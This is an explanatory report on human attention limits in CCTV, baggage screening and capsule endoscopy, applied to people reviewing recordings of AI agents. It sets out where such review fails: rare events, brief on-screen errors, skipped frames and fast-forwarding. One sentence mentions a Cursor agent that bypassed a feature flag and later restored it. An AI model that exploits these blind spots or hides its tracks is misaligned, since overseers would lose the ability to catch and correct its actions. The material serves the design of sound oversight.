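Operators also need to find a particular camera quickly, for instance when a police officer radios in about a street. The experiments in *Searching in CCTV* imitated this by showing students a picture and asking them to find it among 27 still images from Dundee's cameras. In the first experiment, students took about three and a half seconds on average. When the researchers grouped the images by type of place without telling the students, the grouping helped only if there were gaps between the images.

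In the second experiment, students knew where each group was. They took 2.85 seconds to find a picture with grouped images and 3.05 with a random arrangement, whether or not there were gaps. Earlier studies that arranged cameras by geography had found no benefit. Saving a fifth of a second is useful to someone who makes this search hundreds of times a day, but it does not make 27 screens manageable. An operator watching for trouble also doesn't know exactly which picture to look for, as the students did.

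Showing fewer pictures at once may help more than rearranging them. Schreibers and colleagues describe a trial in which ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder. The operators detected objects more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, when they saw one picture at a time than when they saw four together.

### The 16-picture guideline

The usual limits come from Wood and Clarke, as summarised by Schreibers and colleagues. For general surveillance, an operator should have at most 9 pictures on display if they contain considerable movement, and at most 16 if they contain little. The American Public Transportation Association sets a maximum of 10 screens, or fewer if they need careful monitoring.

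The limit of 9 for busy pictures fits Tickner and Poulton's results well. The limit of 16 has less support, because 16 was the largest number they tested and detection had already dropped at that point. Quiet pictures may well be easier, and Wood and his colleagues also ran field trials with road and rail operators. But Schreibers and colleagues thought there was too little of this work to generalise from. They found no hard evidence for any particular number of screens, and many reports of experiments omitted screen size or viewing distance.

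Real control rooms go far beyond these limits. In 11 British control rooms that Gill and Spriggs surveyed, the number of cameras per operator ranged from 27 to 520, and one room displayed up to 175 feeds at once. The control room Dubbeld studied had 1,100 camera views for three operators, about 370 each, and only two operators worked at night. Camera networks also tend to grow. The University of Hull (2020) describes a council control room in northern England that started with 69 cameras in two towns and now has 128 in five. Its staff also monitor alarms for elderly and disabled people.

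The comparison is not quite fair, because the guidelines limit the pictures on display at one time, while a ratio of 520 to 1 counts every camera a person is responsible for, and nobody really watches 520 cameras. According to Schreibers and colleagues, Gill's research found that operators with more than 100 camera views mostly react to reports and are much less likely to detect an incident.

Pikaar notes that operators are often satisfied with far more than 16 screens, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of how much they detect. He suggests counting "scenes" instead, which are groups of related pictures that someone watches for one purpose. At a canal lock, 9 to 12 pictures make up one scene. An experienced operator can safely handle two locks, with up to 24 pictures, but not three. One person can monitor four scenes of tunnel traffic until there is an incident, when a colleague has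 to take over the rest. In the central hall of a large railway station, one scene fully occupies an operator.

These observations come from practice rather than controlled tests, but they are a good reason to distrust any fixed number, because the same person may cope with 24 pictures of ships and be overloaded by one crowded hall.

### A grid of live agent screens

None of these studies tested people on a grid of agent screens, so applying them to agents involves some guesswork. Counting scenes, as Pikaar does, is probably a better guide than counting pictures. Two agents doing unrelated jobs are two scenes, even if each uses a single window, because the viewer has to remember what each agent is supposed to do. Pikaar's examples range from one scene to four, which suggests a handful of agents per person rather than 16, at least if the viewer is supposed to understand what the agents are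 doing.

Agent screens are in some ways harder to monitor than streets. Two seconds may be enough to see a fight, but not to read a form and check the account number the agent entered. If a viewer needs ten seconds per screen and watches nine agents in turn, each agent goes unwatched for 80 seconds at a time. An agent that acts every five seconds will take 16 actions in that time.

Movement is also less helpful than in CCTV. A properly working agent constantly changes its screen, and a harmful click may change it less than an ordinary page load does. Hodgetts and colleagues note that an operator who switches views has to rebuild an understanding of the new scene each time. This presumably takes longer for a half-finished tax return than for a camera view. A viewer who takes control of one agent also stops watching the others, like the tunnel operator dealing with an incident.

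Smaller windows would fit more agents on the display, but the viewer would have just as much material to watch, and at some point the text would become illegible. The Dundee operators' habits suggest showing one agent at full size and the rest as small pictures around it. The viewer would then need a good reason for choosing which agent to enlarge, such as knowing which ones can send payments or delete files.

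A team could find its own limit by planting known faults in live sessions in a test environment and asking the same reviewers to watch one, four and nine agents at once. Some sessions should have no faults, so that the team can count false alarms. The faults should also vary in how long they stay on screen, because reviewers watching a grid may catch most 30-second mistakes but almost no two-second ones.

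## Why rare and unexpected events are missed

A well-rested reviewer with a single screen will still miss things. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in a short session, and they often fail to notice a conspicuous event while attending to something else. Reviewers could easily make both mistakes when watching recordings of agents. An employer may also find careful checking expensive when there is hardly ever anything to find.

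### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to the effect too.

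Wolfe and others explain the effect by two changes in how people search. Searchers give up sooner because they usually find nothing, and they demand more evidence before calling something a target (a stricter decision criterion). Eye tracking supports the idea that they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

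The evidence for a stricter criterion is extensive. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where about half the images contained a target with one where 30% or fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter in the rare condition (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity (d') did not change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

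Becoming stricter when targets are rare can be reasonable. A doubtful case is then more likely to be harmless, so a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible should report fewer of them. In signal detection theory, the best criterion for that purpose is d'/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d', where p is the prevalence. Using this criterion, the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who had a d' of 2.1, would flag 86% of bad sessions if half of all sessions were bad, 37% if 5% were, and 8% if 0.5% were. Few oversight teams would want reviewers to be this strict, but reviewers may drift towards it if nobody tells them how to weigh misses against false alarms.

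Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and widen a category as examples of it become rare. Agent reviewers who seldom learn whether a flag was right may therefore become less strict than laboratory searchers, or may start flagging trivial things.

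Most of these experiments used still images that stayed on the screen. Events that are visible only briefly may be harder to catch. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, had people watch dots move towards an object and press a button if a dot failed to turn away. In the first block, which lasted under two minutes, people missed 29% of targets when half the relevant dots were targets and 40% when only 6% were. The miss rate then fell to about 17% with common targets but rose to as much as 76% with rare ones by the end of roughly half an hour. Each block had only two rare targets, so the 76% is imprecise, but the gap between the two conditions clearly widened.

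Rarity may also reduce sensitivity when people watch a continuous stream. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, asked 56 people to spot images that stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. Sensitivity (d') was higher when more of the images were targets. A person watching an agent live for rare problems could therefore be less able to tell them from normal behavior, which is worse than having an overly strict criterion for reporting them.

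### Planted targets and bursts of common ones

Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Showing half the items at a time didn't help, and neither did showing searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Filming people as they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Having two people search the same images has produced mixed results.

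Taylor and colleagues eliminated the effect by telling people to pick whichever item looked most like the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But people then pick an item in every harmless image too, which is equivalent to a false alarm each time. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how Wolfe and colleagues had more success with bursts of common targets. People searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. At intervals, they also searched ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and they learned whether they had been right. They then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell targets from non-targets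 (d') stayed about the same. In two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners and one with cytologists looking for cervical cancer, bursts again made people more willing to report a target, and d' also rose.

The bursts added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000, and Chen and Howe note that the benefit fades within a few dozen images. They therefore tried planting targets throughout. In their experiments on imitation breast screening, real targets appeared in 4% of images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. They compared this with ordinary double reading, in which two people view each image, so the workload was equal. Planted targets seemed to raise both detections and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they improved d'. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one, although only 13 or 14 people did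 the initial searching in each experiment.

Becker and colleagues got a better result in four experiments with students searching for letters. They scattered 50 planted targets among the ordinary displays. In the fourth experiment, the detection rate for ordinary targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Planting targets helped even without feedback on the planted displays, although students who received feedback were more accurate overall.

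The second of the four experiments matters most for reviewing agents. Students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. Eye tracking in the next experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the target the researchers had planted most often. Wolfe's group had found something similar with luggage. A common tool helped people find a rare tool of another kind, but a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

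Airports also plant targets by adding fictitious weapons to baggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff. When a screener detects one, the system immediately reveals that it was not real. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system, but US performance data are classified, so it is hard to know how much the system helps.

An agent review team could copy this by mixing sessions with known faults into the ordinary queue. The team should probably give reviewers feedback on those sessions, especially the ones they missed, but not tell them after each ordinary session that it was harmless. It should also vary the faults. A reviewer who has seen 50 planted payroll breaches will probably get better at spotting those, but may get no better at noticing that an agent has emailed the wrong customer.

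### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count basketball passes in a video, and 56% of those shown a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game did not notice. When Drew and colleagues placed an image of a gorilla in lung scans, 83% of the radiologists searching for nodules failed to report it.

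Näsholm and colleagues tested this in a CCTV task with 84 infantry personnel, who regularly monitored CCTV at work, and 87 civilians with no such experience. Each person imagined being the operator responsible for an outdoor location. They had to describe aloud anything that might threaten security, such as aggressive or suspicious behaviour, as if to a colleague on the ground.

The footage showed an alley where four people pushed one another, appeared to make a drug deal, and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the back of the scene. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she wore a pirate costume with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. In both she looked straight into the camera and was visible for nine seconds. Twenty other people had been told to look for her in the short clip, and all of them saw her.

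Of the 171 people with no such instruction, 66% failed to report her correctly in a questionnaire straight afterwards. The researchers also used a looser standard that counted any mention of a figure in the background, including one description of a man with a saxophone, and checked what people had said while watching.

| People who failed to | Parcel | Pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Describe her correctly afterwards | 55% | 79% |
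| Mention any background figure afterwards | 24% | 54% |
| Describe her correctly while watching | 70% | 89% |
| Mention any background figure while watching | 54% | 60% |

Relevance to the task helped on most of these measures, but more than half of the viewers still did not describe the parcel correctly afterwards, even though their instructions covered that sort of thing. Many seem to have seen something without identifying it. For an oversight team this is little better than a miss, because a report that "someone was in the background" gives an investigator almost nothing to act on.

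Neither experience nor time on task made a significant difference. Experienced operators missed the parcel more often than civilians (61% against 50%) and the pirate less often (76% against 81%). People who first watched 42 minutes of a mostly empty alley did about as well as people who watched for less than two minutes in total. Each combination of conditions had only about 20 people, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The experienced operators were soldiers whose experience came from military footage, and it might have helped them more with similar scenes.

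The viewers might have noticed more if they had only been watching, because describing a crime aloud is demanding. But reviewing an agent's work also takes concentration. Someone checking whether an agent has entered the right figures on an invoice is following one activity, just as the viewers followed the fight and the theft.

### Paying people to keep checking

A reviewer could also stop looking carefully because it isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have modelled this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises their result.

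In the model, an AI system makes a mistake with probability p, and a worker can correct it. Checking takes effort, which the worker dislikes and the employer cannot see. More effort makes the worker more likely to catch a mistake. The employer pays according to whether the final work is correct. The worker knows p and chooses the level of effort that leaves them best off. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

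Suppose, for example, that a check costs the worker the equivalent of $1 in effort and always catches a mistake if there is one. The employer pays a fixed amount for each correct piece of work. A worker who skips the check loses that payment only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so checking is worthwhile only if p times the payment is at least $1. The employer must pay at least $10 for each correct piece of work if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 at 0.1%. Yin and colleagues prove that the required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero under more complicated payment rules based only on accuracy, including random spot checks.

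Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* notes that a company might rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice uncritically, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert.

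The model leaves out professional pride and fear of blame, both of which probably make real reviewers check more than it predicts. Its result also depends on paying reviewers for accurate work. A bounty for each genuine mistake caught would have to be $1,000 in the 0.1% case, but the employer would pay it only once in a thousand pieces of work, an average of $1 per piece. However, a reviewer might wait months for a bounty, and many people would give up before then.

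Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant mistakes and pay workers a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of the work contains a planted mistake and the bonus is $20, a check is worth $1 to the worker on average, however good the AI is. This works only if workers cannot tell planted mistakes from real ones. The researchers tested the scheme with simulated workers, so it is not yet known whether real people respond as they assumed.

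### Rare failures of unknown form

People reviewing agent recordings are likely to miss both rare and unexpected events. If most sessions are harmless, reviewers will get used to finding nothing, and this will get worse as agents improve. The total harm may still increase. If a company halves its agents' failure rate but runs three times as many sessions, it will have 50% more bad sessions, and reviewers will be more likely to miss each one.

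Reviewers also can't know in advance what a failure will look like. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, lists misread intentions, wrong assumptions, lost context and failed tools among the ways agents go wrong, and warns that apparent success may be only partial. "Watch for anything suspicious" is a poor instruction, though a natural one when failures are so varied. In experiments in *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms*, people missed targets more easily when they knew only the general category than when they knew the specific target.

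It may help to watch each recording twice, once to see whether the agent did the job and once to look for a short list of forbidden actions, such as opening payroll files. Everyone whom Näsholm and colleagues told to look for the woman found her. The second viewing should go ahead even if the first turns up a fault, because radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Watching twice doubles the work, though, and does little to catch failures that nobody thought to list.

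The team can at least measure how often reviewers miss planted faults. It would have to show each reviewer an unfamiliar kind of fault only once, as Näsholm and colleagues did with the pirate, because anyone who learns of one will be looking for another.

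## Reviewing footage faster than real time

Watching every recording twice is practical only if each viewing is short, and the obvious way to shorten one is to fast-forward, as content moderators with quotas to meet do. People can find a familiar figure in quiet CCTV footage at 16 times normal speed. But doctors reviewing videos of the gut miss about half of the abnormalities at common viewing speeds, and can miss considerably more when each image passes too quickly.

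### What fast-forwarding does to an event

An error message that stays on an agent's screen for 1.5 seconds lasts about 0.19 seconds at 8× speed, which may be long enough for a viewer to notice that something appeared but probably not to read it. An agent that acts every five seconds seems to act about every 0.6 seconds, and in laboratory tasks sensitivity generally falls more over time when events arrive quickly. But the viewer also finishes much sooner, and so has less time to tire.

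At high speeds, players usually skip frames. Suppose the software keeps one frame for every two seconds of footage and shows four of these a second, which also gives 8× speed. The 1.5-second error message has a 75% chance (1.5 divided by 2) of appearing in a kept frame, which stays on screen for a quarter of a second. In the other 25% of cases, the message appears and disappears between two kept frames, so even a perfectly attentive viewer will miss it.

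Skipping frames also turns smooth movement into jumps. Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues (2006) tested this with synthetic video in *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery*. Faster-moving targets were easier to detect at 30 frames a second but harder at one frame a second, so movement seems to help a viewer only when there are enough frames to show it as movement. Moderate reductions in frame rate did little harm.

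### Surveillance video at 10 and 20 times normal speed

*Evaluation of Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (Hoferlin, Kurzhals and colleagues, 2012) compared four ways of speeding up surveillance footage, and Kurzhals gives the details in *Fast-Forward Video Visualization* (2012). The researchers animated a cartoon figure, modelled on Wally from the *Where's Wally?* books, to walk through real footage, and 24 people, mostly students, looked for it. A 15-minute video of a car park and road ran at 20× speed, and an 18-minute video of a busy street ran at 10×. Viewers could not pause the video. They pressed a buzzer when they saw the figure, and had two seconds after it disappeared to respond.

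The simplest method was to skip frames. Another, called blending, mixed the skipped frames into the displayed ones, which blurred moving objects. Hoferlin and colleagues also tried keeping the objects sharp and adding ghost images of their earlier positions, and using arrows to show where each object was heading.

At 20×, viewers did clearly better with frame skipping or ghost images than with blending or arrows, on a score that counted both misses and false alarms. At 10×, the only significant difference was between frame skipping and blending. Hoferlin and colleagues were surprised that plain frame skipping worked reasonably well for both identifying objects and following their movement. The arrows and the bright trails behind each object distracted some viewers so much that they overlooked the figure in between.

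The experiment doesn't show how much detection is lost by speeding up, because each speed had its own video and nobody did the task at normal speed. The most useful hint is a pilot in which four people watched the car park at 16× and scored near 100% with all four methods. The researchers then raised the speed to 20× and put more figures in awkward places. So a person looking for one known figure in a quiet scene can apparently watch at very high speed, at least briefly. But it is tiring. The whole search task involved only about ten minutes of video, and Kurzhals writes that many participants were visibly relieved when it was over. One was so overwhelmed that the researchers ran the study again with a replacement.

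Higher speeds may be good enough for someone who only wants to know roughly what an agent did. Kurzhals cites a study by Wildemuth and colleagues that recommended keeping at least one frame in 64. Its participants summarised what had happened and picked out from lists objects they had seen. But at that speed, the kept frames from a recording with 25 frames a second would be 2.6 seconds apart, and the error message would have only a 59% chance of appearing in one of them.

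Spotting a crime on video is harder than finding Wally in a picture, because the viewer has to understand what people are doing. Scott-Brown and Cronin argue in *An instinct for detection* that viewing conditions can determine whether people notice criminal activity on video. Kurzhals cites them for the claim that people are much worse at perceiving such activity in time-lapse recordings.

### Capsule endoscopy and detection by frame rate

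Capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut, provides better evidence on speed. According to *Training in Capsule Endoscopy*, this produces about 8 to 11 hours of footage, which doctors view at 5 to 40 images a second. A typical examination contains 40,000 to 60,000 images, or one to two per second of recording. A doctor who views 15 images a second is therefore watching at roughly ten times the original speed without skipping frames. Like an agent's brief mistake, an abnormality may be visible in only a few images among thousands of normal ones.

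In 2012 the gastroenterologist Eric Goldberg and his colleagues asked 17 doctors who read capsule videos to view 24 clips. Eighteen clips contained an abnormality, visible in fewer than 0.1% of the frames. The team compared the four most common ways of viewing, two with a single image on screen at a time and two with four images together. The detection rates in this table come from gutsandgrowth's *Speed matters* (2012), a physician's summary, and from a Health24 news report (2012). The times on screen are calculations that assume the speeds count individual images and all four images change together.

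| Images shown together | Images per second | Time each image is on screen | Abnormalities detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.07 seconds | About 45% |
| 1 | 25 | 0.04 seconds | About 26% |
| 4 | 20 | 0.20 seconds | About 45% |
| 4 | 30 | 0.13 seconds | About 45% |

When images were shown one at a time, raising the rate from 15 to 25 a second cut detection by more than 40%. But doctors who saw four images together at 30 images a second did as well as those who saw single images at 15. This suggests that how long each image stays on screen matters more than the number of images per second. Doubling the rate from 15 to 30 images a second shortens a 50,000-image video from 56 minutes to 28.

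According to Health24, Goldberg told Reuters Health that doctors need to be reading "much more slowly". His results support avoiding the fastest single-image setting, but they don't show that going slower than 15 images a second would help, because his team didn't test it. The doctors missed more than half of the abnormalities even in the better modes, so speed was evidently not the only problem. A speed that suits one kind of target may also be much too fast for another. The doctors found 69% of abnormal blood vessels, 46% of masses and polyps, 38% of ulcers and erosions, and only 17% of cases of bleeding.

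Professional advice is more cautious than the table suggests. *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* recommends about 10 images a second when they are shown one at a time. It cites European guidance that allows up to 20 when several are shown together, and advises slowing down further in the upper part of the small bowel. It also describes the loss of detection from faster reading or multiple images as small but measurable, much smaller than the loss Goldberg's team found with single images.

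### Experience and several recordings in a row

Experience made no significant difference among Goldberg's 17 doctors. The best found 14 of the 18 abnormalities after reading only 45 capsule videos before the study, while the worst had read far more and found three. But all 17 already did this work. Beg, Card and colleagues (2018) compared 16 experienced readers with 16 novices in *How many capsule endoscopy cases can be read before accuracy is affected?* The experienced readers detected 48% of abnormalities on average, and the novices 21%. Some training therefore seems to help a lot, even if further years of practice add little.

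Each person in that study read six videos in a row, in random order, and chose a speed from a set range. Experienced readers' accuracy fell after the first video and then levelled off. Novices' accuracy did not change significantly and may have risen slightly, perhaps because they were still learning. Reading a video took 32 minutes on average, so the experienced readers' decline came after about half an hour of work.

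Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because the experienced readers may have started to hurry. People read the sixth video 25% faster than the first, finishing nearly ten minutes sooner, and higher frame rates went with lower accuracy, especially among novices. But people chose their own speeds, and careless readers may have preferred to go fast. If so, slowing them down would help less than the correlation suggests. Neither self-reported fatigue nor a computer test of alertness was significantly related to detection, so a supervisor could not have used either to decide when someone should stop.

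The mammography experts also sped up, apparently without much harm, but each image stayed in view until they moved on. An agent reviewer who gradually speeds up a video is more like the capsule readers, so watching the riskiest sessions first would be sensible.

### Slowing down when the picture changes

Ordinary fast-forward plays empty and busy stretches at the same speed. Adaptive fast-forward varies the speed, usually by speeding up when the picture is stable and slowing down when it changes.

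*Controlling the Display of Capsule Endoscopy Video for Diagnostic Assistance* (Vu, Echigo and colleagues, 2009) describes software that varies the playback speed of capsule videos without skipping any frames. The software measures how much the colours and the position of the picture change between consecutive images, uses these differences to classify what the camera is doing, and then calculates how long to wait before showing the next image. The researchers used doctors' assessments to help choose the settings. In tests, doctors took about 32.5 minutes per video, compared with the usual 45 to 120 minutes, and found a similar number of abnormalities as they did with an existing system.

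Two readings can turn up the same number of abnormalities without turning up the same ones. *Use of rapid reading software to reduce capsule endoscopy reading times* (Beg, Wronska and colleagues, 2020) tested software that leaves out repetitive images, which cut reading time by an average of 40%. Readers found 936 abnormalities in both the normal and quick readings, and another 1,186 in only one of the two. They missed 647 of these in the normal reading and 539 in the quick reading.

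The researchers reported accuracy of 70% for the normal reading and 75% for the quick one. Those figures exclude any abnormalities that both readings missed. Another way to estimate detection is to check each reading against the other. Of the 1,583 abnormalities found in the quick reading, the normal reading also found 59%, and of the 1,475 found in the normal reading, the quick one also found 63%. Even these estimates may be too high, because obvious abnormalities are easy to find in both readings, although false alarms would make them too low. The software saved a lot of time with no measurable loss of accuracy, but mainly because the normal reading was not very reliable either.

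Other programs save more time by leaving out more images. *New Generation Express View* reports that in a trial of 126 patients, the median reading time fell from 71 minutes to 13. The quick reading at first identified 86% of the patients in whom the standard reading found something significant. This rose to 97% after doctors reviewed the segments where the two readings disagreed and reclassified the findings. A doctor who does only the quick reading can't make that comparison, so 86% is probably a better guide to routine use.

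A program called TOP100 goes further and selects only 100 images from the whole video. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)*, a study of 111 patients with visible bleeding, the median reading time was 1.9 minutes, against 23 with standard reading. The images showed an abnormality in 76 of the 84 patients in whom standard reading had found one, including all 12 with active bleeding. Results were worse in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, which covered nearly 1,400 examinations. The images led to a diagnosis in 27.5% of examinations, against 36.0% with standard reading. They showed 64% of cases of active bleeding and only about 9% of cases of one type of abnormality.

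Software can also keep every frame and mark the suspicious parts. EMJ's *Capsule Endoscopy Review Times Cut With AI* reports a study of 249 examinations from six hospitals in which such marks increased detection and shortened reading time. The arrows in Hoferlin and colleagues' experiment were less helpful, perhaps because they pointed at everything that moved.

### Fast-forwarding an agent's screen

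Adaptive playback should work better on screen recordings than on footage of the gut, because most of the screen doesn't change while an agent is planning or waiting for a page, and software can easily detect this. Suppose a 30-minute session contains 6 minutes of activity and 24 minutes of waiting, and a reviewer has 6 minutes to watch it. At a constant 5× speed, a 1.5-second error message lasts 0.3 seconds. If the player instead runs the waiting periods at 40×, they take only 36 seconds, which leaves enough time to play the active parts at about 1.1×. The message then lasts about 1.35 seconds. The advantage would be much smaller if the agent were busy throughout.

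The player should slow down for small changes as well as large ones, because a wrong digit in an account number changes only a few pixels, while loading an ordinary page changes nearly the whole screen. If there is a trace of the agent's actions, slowing down at every click and key press would be safer than relying on the amount of visible change. Relying on visible change would also slow the video needlessly for blinking cursors and animated advertisements.

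The success at 16× probably doesn't carry over to recordings of AI agents, because people can recognise Wally at a glance but have to read a form. At high speed, a reviewer might be able to tell that an agent opened the payroll application, but not that it entered the wrong salary. Setting a minimum time on screen for each new page may therefore work better than fixing the playback speed. Showing four successive pages together would keep each on screen longer, as it did for the capsule images, but the reviewer would have four pages to read at once.

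Jerky movement is less of a problem in agent recordings than in CCTV, since one page replaces another abruptly even at normal speed. Blending frames would be worse, because it would overlay the text of one page on another. When something looks wrong, the reviewer can replay it at normal speed. This is also safer than slow motion, which can make an action seem more deliberate.

Some session recordings consist of timed screenshots, so they have gaps even at normal speed. If the software takes a screenshot every two seconds, the error message has the same 25% chance of going unrecorded, and slower playback won't recover it. A reviewer who sees an unexplained jump between two screenshots has to check the trace to find out what happened.

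## Searching footage to answer a question

Someone who already knows roughly what happened can skip most of a recording. "Who came through this door at 14:10?" may take a few minutes to answer, and the viewer can stop once the person appears. "Is anything wrong here?" is much harder to answer, because viewers who find nothing can't tell whether they missed something. Police mostly use recorded CCTV to answer specific questions like the first, and when they have footage, it is useful about two-thirds of the time.

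### How a question narrows the search

If a building has 20 cameras that each record for eight hours a day, they produce 160 hours of footage daily. To answer the question about 14:10, the viewer needs to watch only about five minutes of footage of one door, which allows a couple of minutes either side in case a clock is wrong. If a witness remembers a red coat, the viewer can also dismiss most people at a glance, much as viewers could pick out Wally at 16 times normal speed.

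A question also changes what the viewer expects. People searching for rare targets tend to give up early, but someone looking for a robbery that a victim has reported has good reason to keep looking. However, the question can be wrong. If the witness misremembers the time by an hour, the five minutes won't contain the answer. A viewer looking for a red coat may also overlook someone else carrying a laptop out of the building.

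### Halving the footage

If an event leaves a lasting change, a searcher can find it without watching much of anything. Suppose a bicycle stands in view of a camera at 09:00 and is gone at 17:00. The searcher jumps to the middle of the recording, 13:00, and checks whether the bicycle is there. If it is, the theft happened later, and the searcher can ignore the whole morning. The next look goes to the middle of what remains. This method is called bisection, or binary search. Here is how it would go if the thief took the bicycle at 14:10:

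| Look | Time checked | Bicycle | Footage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:00 | There | 4 hours |
| 2 | 15:00 | Gone | 2 hours |
| 3 | 14:00 | There | 1 hour |
| 4 | 14:30 | Gone | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 14:15 | Gone | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 14:07:30 | There | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 14:11:15 | Gone | 3.75 minutes |
| 8 | 14:09:22 | There | 1.9 minutes |
| 9 | 14:10:19 | Gone | 56 seconds |

Halving an eight-hour recording nine times, with one look each time, leaves just under a minute of footage. If each look takes ten seconds, the searcher can find the theft and watch it in about two and a half minutes. Playing the whole recording at 16× speed would take half an hour. Doubling the length of the recording adds only one look, so a week of footage takes 14 looks.

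If the searcher gets one look wrong, they continue in the wrong half of the footage. A searcher who is right on 95% of looks has a 63% chance of getting all nine right. A mistake usually becomes obvious at the end, because the last minute of footage won't show the bicycle disappearing.

Bisection is less reliable if the change can reverse. If the owner rides the bicycle to lunch and brings it back before the theft, the search may find the owner's departure instead of the theft. If someone borrows the bicycle and returns it by 17:00, the first and last pictures look the same, so there is no visible change to search for. Comparing the first and last versions of the code would likewise miss the Cursor agent's bypass of a feature flag, because the agent later restored the flag.

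The method fails when an event leaves no trace. A railway platform can look the same a minute before and a minute after a shove, and an agent's screen can look the same before and after the agent opens a payroll spreadsheet for two seconds and closes it. A reviewer who checks the recording at 13:00 then can't tell which half to keep. Checking nine random moments in an eight-hour recording would give about a 1 in 1,600 chance of catching the spreadsheet.

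Lasting changes are also often out of view in agent recordings. A fixed camera shows the bicycle stand all day, but a screen shows a folder only while the agent has it open. If a file has disappeared and the team keeps saved copies of the folder, it would be better to bisect those copies than the recording. Software developers already search the history of their code this way to find the change that introduced a bug. Once the team knows when the file disappeared, they can use the recording to see what the agent was doing then.

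When an event leaves no lasting change, the searcher has to rely on a description of it, and software can help. The Video Browser Showdown, an annual live contest, tests people using such software. In its known-item tasks, the organisers show or describe one scene, and teams have a few minutes to find it in a collection of a thousand hours or more. Teams depend on software to find candidate scenes, and the best teams often identify the right one in time.

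The contest also has open-ended tasks, in which teams find as many scenes as they can that fit a general description. A known-item task ends with one correct answer, but there is no complete list of correct answers for an open-ended task, so judges check submissions as they arrive and a team can't be sure when it has found everything. These tasks are still easier in one respect than overseeing an agent, because the organisers tell the teams what to look for.

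### How often recorded CCTV helps police

*The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) analysed 251,195 crimes recorded between 2011 and 2015 by British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways. At the end of each investigation, a supervisor stated on a form whether CCTV had been useful and, if not, why.

| What happened | Share of crimes |
|---|---|
| Footage was useful | 29.4% |
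| No camera covered the place | 29.2% |
| Officers did not request footage | 20.1% |
| Police viewed footage, but it did not show the incident | 10.5% |
| The images were too poor | 4.9% |
| The system recorded over the footage | 2.9% |
| The CCTV system was faulty | 2.4% |
| Police requested or received the wrong footage | 0.5% |

Police had footage in 45% of cases, and it was useful in 65% of those. When CCTV didn't help, it was usually because police had no footage. Ashby thinks this explains some of the more pessimistic claims about CCTV, such as a widely quoted police figure that it solved only 3% of London's street robberies. Cases where no camera was present are not evidence that footage is useless.

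The 10.5% is harder to interpret. When a supervisor reports that footage did not show the incident, the report may be right, or the officer who watched the footage may have missed something, and there is no way to tell which from the form.

CCTV was useful in 62% of robbery investigations but only 11% of drug investigations. Police tend to find drugs by searching someone, which gives them both the evidence and a suspect.

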